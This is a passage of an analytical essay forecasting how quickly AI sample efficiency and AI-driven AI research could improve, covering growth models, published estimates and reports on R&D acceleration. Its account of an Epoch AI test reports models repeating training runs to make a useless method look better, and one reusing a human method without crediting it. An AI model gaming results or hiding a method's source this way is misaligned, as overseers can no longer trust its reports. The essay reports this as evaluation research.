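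Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should count as efficient learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and similar games from 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important if all but 100 of the games had taken place "in its head". A person playing chess in their head hardly takes in anything else, so imagination uses up some of their limited hours. This seems a fair objection when comparing an AI's learning method with the brain's, but it matters less for forecasting when AI could learn a job, because real experience of the job is usually what's scarce.

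A bigger problem is that the imagined world has to be accurate. An Atari game has a few simple rules, whereas a sales negotiation depends on what two people know, want and suspect about each other. Nobody has built a simulation general enough to train a language model for that kind of work. Driving may be an intermediate case. In the discussion of *Dissolving*, its author gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving.

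For text, the equivalent of imagined practice is to have a model rewrite the training material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 rewritten versions of each web page to the original 200 million tokens. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real data, and further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next helped more, as much as having 1.8 times the data, and the gain had not clearly levelled off. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the new text, which had trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens. The researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation, partly because the gain was larger when the model being trained was stronger.

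Together, these gains in pretraining are far too small to close Patel's gap in words, which would take 16 to 20 doublings. Multiplying the 8.5-fold saving from size by 5.17 for better training and 1.8 for rewriting gives about 80-fold, or just over six doublings. This overstates the total, because the 5.17 already includes some of the benefit of larger models. At least nine more doublings would have to come from methods that nobody has yet shown to work on language.

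### Learning in context and new methods

In-context learning may be a quicker way to close the gap for new skills, because models already learn far more efficiently from context than they do in training. Davidson expects it to improve enormously, but thinks this would probably require models to record their thoughts in a richer form than words, which researchers call "neuralese". After a year with a difficult client, a person has a sense of how the client will react but would struggle to write it all down for a successor. A model that can pass only written notes to its later self has the same difficulty.

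Nobody has measured how much neuralese would help. The board-game results suggest that gains from learning in context can come suddenly, since the best models went from no measurable learning to nearly human learning within months. But the lessons from ten games fit into a short series of notes. The same method might work much less well for a skill that takes years to learn, unless developers find a reliable way to turn what a model learns in context into lasting changes to its parameters.

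An entirely new learning method could bring the largest gain. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two companies trying to find one. Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, estimates that people learn with between 100,000 and a million times less data than current models. It is considering new measures of error and a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors.

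*Dissolving* argues that a better version of gradient descent is unlikely to close much of the gap. Researchers have searched for one for over a decade, and many leading developers still use Adam, a procedure from the start of that period. The brain's way of adjusting its connections probably wouldn't help either, because it has to work with slow and noisy cells. Some of the brain's other tricks may be easier to copy. For example, developers have imitated curiosity by rewarding programs for reaching unfamiliar situations, and programs trained this way eventually beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection.

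The brain shows that a much more sample-efficient method exists, but not how hard it is to find. Gains in sample efficiency could therefore supply all twenty doublings next year or none for decades.

### Whether faster learners are narrower

The trade-off Hall described between the speed and range of learning may limit all these gains. A program that can fit only straight lines can learn one from two points, but it will never learn a curve. If it could fit any shape, it could learn the curve, but it would need many more points.

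Hall replied that a community can try many biases at once. In a post for the Foresight Institute, he added that each person seems to have their own more or less arbitrary balance between speed and range, so a scientific community covers what no single member could. He predicted that the learning machines of the near future would be specialists, because customers want specific things done reliably, and that the truly general learners would be organisations of these specialists.

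The market has mostly gone the other way, since companies now sell one general model for thousands of tasks. But his point about communities has become stronger. A developer could train a thousand models with different biases on the same data and keep whichever predicted new cases best. That takes a thousand times as much computation but hardly any more data, as long as the models can learn from the same examples. Robots that have to learn by trial and error would still each need their own experience.

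The trade-off between learning quickly and learning broadly also doesn't seem to limit AI at present. People do both better than current models, so a learner can evidently improve a lot at both before it has to choose between them. A bias does no harm if it is true of everything the learner will meet. For example, assuming that objects continue to exist when out of sight speeds up a child's learning and rarely misleads the child.

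Davidson offers some evidence that efficient learning methods can be general. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. These examples show that a method can transfer even when the skills it produces do not. They are weaker evidence about future methods, because the transformer achieved its breadth with a lot of data, and a method that needs a million times less may have to assume more about the world.

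### How much room there is above human learning

AI may need to learn much faster than people, not just as fast, to match their capabilities. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after the first fully automated AI researchers arrive. The first two to six would bring AI up to the efficiency of human learning, and the other four to ten would take it beyond.

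The researchers estimated how far learning could improve beyond the human level by listing ways human learning falls short of the ideal and guessing the size of each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Giving a learner the size of a brain much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
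| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the most favourable differences between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Improving the basic learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Letting learners share thoughts directly instead of in words | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, the low guesses come to about 7,000 and the high guesses to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The researchers reduced the upper figure from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the items may overlap. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. One reason they give for doubt is that the largest gain on record is about a hundredfold over three years, in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

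The estimate is of compute efficiency, and much of it doesn't come from learning more from each example. The first three rows cover more or better data and account for between 90-fold and 300-million-fold of the total. The other four, which come closer to describing a better learner, account for between 80-fold and 300,000-fold. In the fastest case calculated earlier, the AI was learning about 64 times as fast as a person by the time it reached capability parity. If these guesses are anywhere near right, even the low end of 80-fold is just enough for that. They don't show how quickly anyone could achieve such gains.

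### Many copies and one lesson

A company can also multiply how much its AI learns each day by running more copies, without improving the learning method. Suppose that each copy learns a thousandth as much from an hour of work as a person does. Ten thousand copies working around the clock gather 240,000 hours of experience a day, which is worth 240 hours of a person's experience. A person who works an eight-hour day gets eight hours, so if the copies can pool everything they learn, the system learns thirty times as much per day as the person.

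What an AI learns is also cheap to reuse. Patel imagines a person who could become a competent programmer only by reading every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be old before starting work and could then handle only one project at a time. A company that trains an AI pays for each lesson once, and every copy benefits. A lesson that costs $10 million and improves a billion sessions costs one cent per session. But every new doctor in the United States must complete college, medical school and residency.

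Patel expects this advantage to become far greater once models can learn on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi quotes him as saying that we might then see an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms, because one model would combine the experience of all its copies across the economy.

Copies of an AI can't yet share everything they learn. Patel compares the present method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He thinks nobody will learn to play that way, however good the notes become. Zvi replies that the notes can run to millions of words, and that a developer can send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as necessary. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi also quotes, thinks reinforcement learning could work much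 as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He says current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each adjustment, but he regards these as differences of degree and expects both to improve.

Greenblatt's view seems more plausible now that the best models have nearly matched people at learning a board game, although they learned through notes. If he is right, copying can make up for inefficient learning where similar work goes on in many places at once, as in customer service or programming. It helps much less with rare events, such as a company's first merger, which happens only once however many copies there are.

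### Whether frozen skills are enough

Sceptics object that a vast stock of skills, however a company acquires it, is not general intelligence. They think a skill that can't adapt is worth much less than its test score suggests, because the world, unlike a test, keeps changing.

Their favourite example is AlphaStar. DeepMind had stopped training it before it played on the public StarCraft II servers, so it could not learn from those games. Its win rate eventually levelled off within the top league, which has only about 200 players in each region. Some leading players suspect this happened because they had played it often enough to work out its weaknesses. On this view, AlphaStar would have the advantage in a five-game match played in one sitting, but would lose it to the human over a hundred games in a month. The evidence is anecdotal, but the reasoning is sound for any opponent that learns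 while the AI does not.

Developers could respond by updating their models more often. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, expects companies to add new training every week and eventually every day, using more and more experience from real work. This would help if thousands of copies had encountered the new tactic by the end of the week. But if it had appeared in only ten games, an AI trained with a method that needs thousands of examples would still learn almost nothing from the update. It would have to learn the tactic in context or practise against it in simulation.

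How much this matters depends on the job. Patel thinks much office work consists of common tasks that companies can prepare a model for in advance, even if teaching each skill takes hundreds of experts. Other jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

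In 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The result contradicts some sceptics' claim that models with frozen skills cannot do original research. Late in 2025, one sceptic had argued that language models had read nearly everything and answered billions of prompts without producing a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Claude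 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof refutes the claim that a model can only repeat what is in its training data. It also shows that AI can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, even though it needs far more text than any of them to learn the subject. Weak sample efficiency is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to remain less capable than people, at least in mathematics.

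An AI's success in mathematics isn't evidence that its learning rate has risen, and mathematics is unusually well suited to a slow learner. Mathematicians have written down most of what they know, and a model can try an idea thousands of times and have a computer check the result. It also doesn't face an opponent who adapts to its last attempt, as it would in StarCraft. The objection that slow learning would hold an AI back remains much stronger in the work of a diplomat or company founder, who may get only one attempt and can't check beforehand whether it will work.

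## Testing whether each further gain stays as easy as the last

The slow-learner argument assumes that each doubling of the learning rate takes as long as the one before. Small departures from this assumption hardly matter over a few doublings, but over twenty they can make the difference between AI catching up with people in about a year and in half a century.

### What constant returns are worth

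Suppose the first doubling takes a time d, and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. If q is 1.2, for example, every doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The total time for n doublings is

T = d × (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1)

The table shows the results when the first doubling takes three months. Seven doublings close a gap of just over a hundredfold, and twenty close a gap of a millionfold.

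| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Seven doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer | 3.2 years | 47 years |
| 5% longer | 2.0 years | 8.3 years |
| The same | 1.75 years | 5 years |
| 5% less | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 20% less | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

The slowest case takes about three times as long as the fastest to close the smaller gap, and nearly forty times as long to close the millionfold gap. The twentieth doubling alone takes eight years in the slowest case and 32 hours in the fastest.

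Closing a hundredfold gap takes about seven doublings, and closing a millionfold gap takes about twenty. If every doubling takes the same time, the larger gap adds only about three years, so the size of the original gap makes little difference. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the larger gap adds 43 years. The assumption of steady growth therefore matters much more if AI learns a million times more slowly than humans than if it learns a hundred times more slowly.

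Existing measurements aren't enough to determine whether each doubling takes more time than the last, less time, or the same. Three doublings, slightly more than *EdgeBench* covers, would take nine months at a steady pace, about eleven if each took 20 per cent longer than the last, and just over seven if each took 20 per cent less time. A difference of two months is easy to miss when the data consist of a few model releases.

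### Harder ideas and more researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two opposing effects. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. But better AI can do more of that work, so a company can do more research without hiring anyone.

Developers have already made some of the easy improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. Once a developer has done this, they can't get the same gain again.

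People argued about these forces long before AI could do any useful research. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called one of the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

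The thesis does not cover how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a year, the same kind of steady growth that the slow-learner argument assumes. If the thesis fails and each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started, even though every generation improves on the last.

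In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a question about returns on investment. If an AI puts its thinking into improving itself, how much additional thinking ability does it get back, and is that enough to produce the next improvement? He looked for an answer in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. These are distant comparisons, but there was little direct evidence at the time.

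Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* recounts that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen expected a "complexity brake". He argued that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. One piece of evidence for this view is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That's weak evidence about AI, because patent counts also depend on the law and on what inventors choose to patent, and because inventions in that period did little to increase the supply of inventors.

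### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh the two forces with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much a company gets out of each unit of computation. Let E be the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding research effort at any one time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

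The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. The higher β is, the faster the effort needed for each further 1% improvement grows.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Twice as good software then supplies twice as much research effort, so E equals kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

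(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

The constant c equals k^λ and sets the initial pace. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, because A^(λ−β) then rises as the software improves, and slows down if λ is less than β. If they are equal, A^(λ−β) is always 1 and growth stays steady.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If each takes 20 per cent longer than the last, β exceeds λ by 0.26, and if each takes 20 per cent less time, λ exceeds β by 0.32. After full automation, constant returns would be a coincidence, because β and λ are unrelated and would have to be equal.

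Before full automation, steady growth in software is less surprising, because companies can offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas by expanding their research staff by the same percentage every year. A steady past trend is therefore poor evidence that gains stay equally easy. It may have held only because companies kept adding researchers fast enough. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the staff by about 4,000. No company could hire that many people, so AI would have to supply the growth.

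The equation is also flawed because it predicts infinite progress in a finite time when λ exceeds β. In the example where each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take fifteen months. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and there is a limit to how fast chips can run. At best, the equation describes a period of progress before it reaches some limit.

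### Estimating the returns

Economists combine the two exponents into a single number, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement supplies more than enough research to produce the next, and slows if r is below 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts with a measurement from image recognition and adjusts it five times.

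| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows companies to train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pretraining | 4 |
| The computing power available for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
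| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments first almost triple the measured figure and then cut it by more than two thirds, so the final estimate depends more on the researchers' judgement than on the data, as they more or less acknowledge. For example, to account for greater capability, they doubled the figure after one kind of evidence suggested a factor of 1.7 and another suggested 2.5.

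They put the odds that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent, because they treat r as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, and 58 per cent of that scale lies above 1. A range of 0.3 to 2.7 would give 45 per cent.

Chan and colleagues use estimates from three fields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1. They also warn that computing power grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this growth, in which case the estimates of r are too high.

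Even people who agree that r is above 1 can disagree about how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about seventeen months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

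With Forethought's median values, each doubling initially takes 97 per cent as long as the one before. If these ratios stayed fixed and the first doubling took three months, twenty doublings would take about one year using Chan and colleagues' figures and 3.7 years using Forethought's. They would take about 350 years with Forethought's lower value of r and about 1.7 years with its upper value.

The difference comes mainly from λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Forethought uses 0.6 and then halves the effect because research also needs computing power, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow values above 1. The slower acceleration therefore seems more plausible, although the direction is still uncertain.

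These estimates also mostly measure compute efficiency, and the learning rate may not rise in proportion to it. If the learning rate grew only as the square root of software quality, twenty doublings of the learning rate would take forty doublings of software quality. Those software doublings would still come faster and faster if r were above 1.

There is less evidence about returns in sample efficiency. Forethought's earlier paper cites an analysis in which the amount of play needed to reach a given level at Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months. Estimating r from that trend would require knowing how much research went into the improvement. Success with one kind of algorithm also isn't a good guide to another. The same paper cites a study of algorithms for large problems in which nearly half of the types examined had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled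 in efficiency in less than a year on average.

### Improving efficiency and capability together

Using a single measure of software quality assumes that many mediocre researchers can substitute for one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

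His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He concludes that progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose research consists of ten essential tasks of equal size, and AI can do nine. However efficient the AI becomes, people still have to do the tenth. If every researcher moves to that task, research can speed up at most tenfold. Suppose instead that AI learns to do all ten tasks but never becomes more efficient. The company then has to spread the same computing power over more work, so its supply of AI research stops growing.

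Tadepalli estimates the returns to each kind of progress in the same way as r, by comparing its growth with the growth in research effort. His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. In his calculation, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, so efficiency grows only slightly faster than staff. His four sources for efficiency differ widely, with one implying improvement of about 9 per cent a year and another more than threefold.

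Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. It relies on METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still requires people, and he attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software.

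Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and mostly describe past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 per cent of cases.

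Neither of these quantities is sample efficiency. Tadepalli's efficiency is mainly about how little compute a trained model needs to run, and an AI could improve greatly on that without needing fewer examples to learn anything.

If AI learns slowly, his estimate of its capability may still be too optimistic. In the model, AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But a slow learner may finish a week of familiar programming and fail at an hour's work that depends on an unfamiliar idea. If research contains many such hours, the share of work that needs people will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests. On the other hand, the model includes only a small benefit from AI becoming better than the best people at choosing what to work on, which could speed up research a great deal.

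### Whether a slow learner can do the research

Some AI research suits a slow learner well. A program can change one setting, train a small model, check the score and repeat this thousands of times. Other research depends on drawing the right lesson from a few expensive experiments, which is much closer to the kind of learning that AI does poorly.

Tadepalli describes a related model in which researchers pick apples from a tree and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Progress would come in a burst while AI picked the lower apples, then slow down until it could reach higher. A forecaster who measured the doubling time during the burst would be far too optimistic, while one who measured it during the slowdown could be too pessimistic, because the next improvement in AI might bring another layer of apples within reach.

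The post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks for this pattern in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its example of a deep contribution is Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's parameters. Human researchers developed it, and it cut the training time by 21 per cent. AI has been more successful at refining known approaches. In one case, an AI system's program for graphics chips beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. Experts found its strategy similar to the best human programmers' but "executed better".

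Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a version of the contest that comes closer to measuring sample efficiency, because it counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The best result claimed on the public leaderboard was 2,600 steps. If each step uses the same amount of text, that saves a fifth of the data, which is about a third of one doubling in sample efficiency, while the slow-learner argument requires up to twenty doublings.

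*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a better way to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced it.

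GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous assessment would give GPT-5.6 Sol 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and the model seems to have recalled it from earlier work. When they failed to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

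This evidence is unusually direct because the task was to improve learning itself. It suggests that the AI systems of mid-2026 were poor at the research the argument depends on. The misleading results also matter, because if a company has to check every claimed discovery by hand, its human staff limit how much additional research AI can supply.

But the comparison was harder on the AIs than it looks, because the researchers chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. Nobody gave a group of human researchers the same budget and asked them to match that method. The test also covers only one invention, so it provides little evidence of how often AI would succeed over hundreds of attempts.

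GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, showed signs of having memorised the paper but still didn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where it came from. Owen and Bye conclude that putting an idea into practice also remains an obstacle, though they add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

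Public records of algorithmic progress showed a similar pattern in August 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven problems, including image recognition, file compression, chess and the nanoGPT speedrun. Progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them, although language models had contributed to two. But discovery had visibly sped up in mathematics and in the search for software vulnerabilities.

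One of the seven, the matrix multiplication exponent, has changed completely since then. It describes how quickly the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Over decades, human researchers had brought it down from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), reports that OpenAI's AI found a faster method and then proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25.

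The result shows that AI can suddenly speed up a line of research that had become very difficult for people. It also ended that line of research, because the proof rules out any lower exponent. Large gains can continue until research reaches a limit, after which no further gain is possible. Nobody has a comparable proof of how little data a learner could need.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

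Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every eight hours of human labour. These figures measure how much work AI does, and a company could produce far more code and experiments without making faster progress.

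METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

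Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

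Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of overall progress probably requires a much larger increase in research effort, which Cotra (2026) roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better software and more computation, so if computation grows as before, software must improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computation for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.

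Cotra argues that the required figure is probably higher by now, at around ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that even its measured eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain.

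By Cotra's calculation, Anthropic's human staff cannot grow fast enough to sustain the new pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. If progress stays at twice the old rate while the company's AI becomes much more useful, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas is cancelling out the additional help. If progress keeps getting faster, the additional help is outweighing that difficulty. One year at about twice the old pace is too short to tell which is happening.

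Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. That is evidence against an early slowdown at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the tenth or twentieth doubling will be as easy as the earlier ones, because a company that works at twice its old rate for a year makes only about as much progress as it used to make in two.

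METR's result weakens the claim that a slow learner can't contribute much to AI research. Anthropic's models still seem to need far more examples than people do, yet they apparently help a great deal. But the result gives little evidence about whether their help makes new models more sample-efficient, because the index doesn't measure how many examples a model needed.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

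The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real, since the companies could be using AI in different ways or at different stages of research, or it may come from measurement. Google's index could hold steady even if AI were replacing a lot of routine labour, as long as ideas were also getting harder to find. METR's own estimate for Anthropic is close to no change under some methods.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI can account for much of a company's progress without making that progress faster than before. The remark may also reflect newer models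 than those in the report. But Kavukcuoglu was talking about how Google builds its models, and a company can release better models more often while each one still needs as much text and practice as the last.

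## Checking for bottlenecks in data, experiments and compute

A bottleneck reduces the benefit of each improvement in learning, unlike diminishing returns, which make each improvement harder to get. Suppose a job takes a person ten years to learn, with five years of study and practice and five years of waiting for results, such as whether a new product sells. A learner that studies and practices twice as fast still needs 7.5 years, because the waiting takes just as long. Even one that studies and practices infinitely fast has to wait five years for results, so it only halves the total time.

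If s is how fast the AI studies compared with a person, its overall learning rate for this job, compared with the human rate, is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

| Speed of study, compared with a person | Overall learning rate, compared with a person |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.02 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

The waiting hardly matters while the AI is slow. When the AI studies at a hundredth of human speed, doubling its speed of study almost doubles its overall learning rate. At human speed, doubling it raises the overall rate by only a third, and at ten times human speed by about 5 per cent. A steady trend before rate parity therefore doesn't reveal this kind of limit. The limit delays capability parity most. In the earlier example where the AI's learning rate stopped growing at twice the human level, capability parity took 23 years instead of 3.2.

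The same arithmetic applies to AI research. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output.

### Waiting for results

A company usually can't make results arrive sooner, but it can wait for many of them at once. A thousand copies of an AI, each managing a different team, could find out within the same year whether a thousand new employees were good choices. If the copies pool what they learn, together they can learn far more than twice as fast as a person.

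Extra copies help less when each trial depends on the result of the last. If a skill takes five rounds of trial and error and each round takes a year, nobody can learn it from experience in less than five years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

The article also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. Self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each version can learn from real driving. Slow feedback probably explains only part of the delay, since early developers also lacked today's sensors and learning methods.

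People have to wait for results too. A person new to drug research can't find out any sooner than an AI whether a medicine adds years to life. Slow feedback therefore helps people with decades of experience keep their lead, but it doesn't help a human beginner stay ahead of an AI beginner.

### Work that nobody has recorded

A more basic problem is that an AI may have nothing to learn from for many jobs. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

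Reed observes that AI gets good at what it can practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people take. Programming is the main exception, because code is both the record and the work itself. Reed compares training AI for other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game *Dominion* but isn't a great player.

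He then guesses that teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed. He thinks most other jobs lack training data in the same way now. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a learner that needs a million times fewer examples can't learn without any.

Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether it is improving. Even in programming, automatic graders are unreliable. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions the graders accept.

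Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, whether customers will buy a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so the answer can't be found in a simulator. Reed takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. He concludes that an AI improving in isolation would mostly get better at tests, and that real skill would have to come from using AI throughout the economy.

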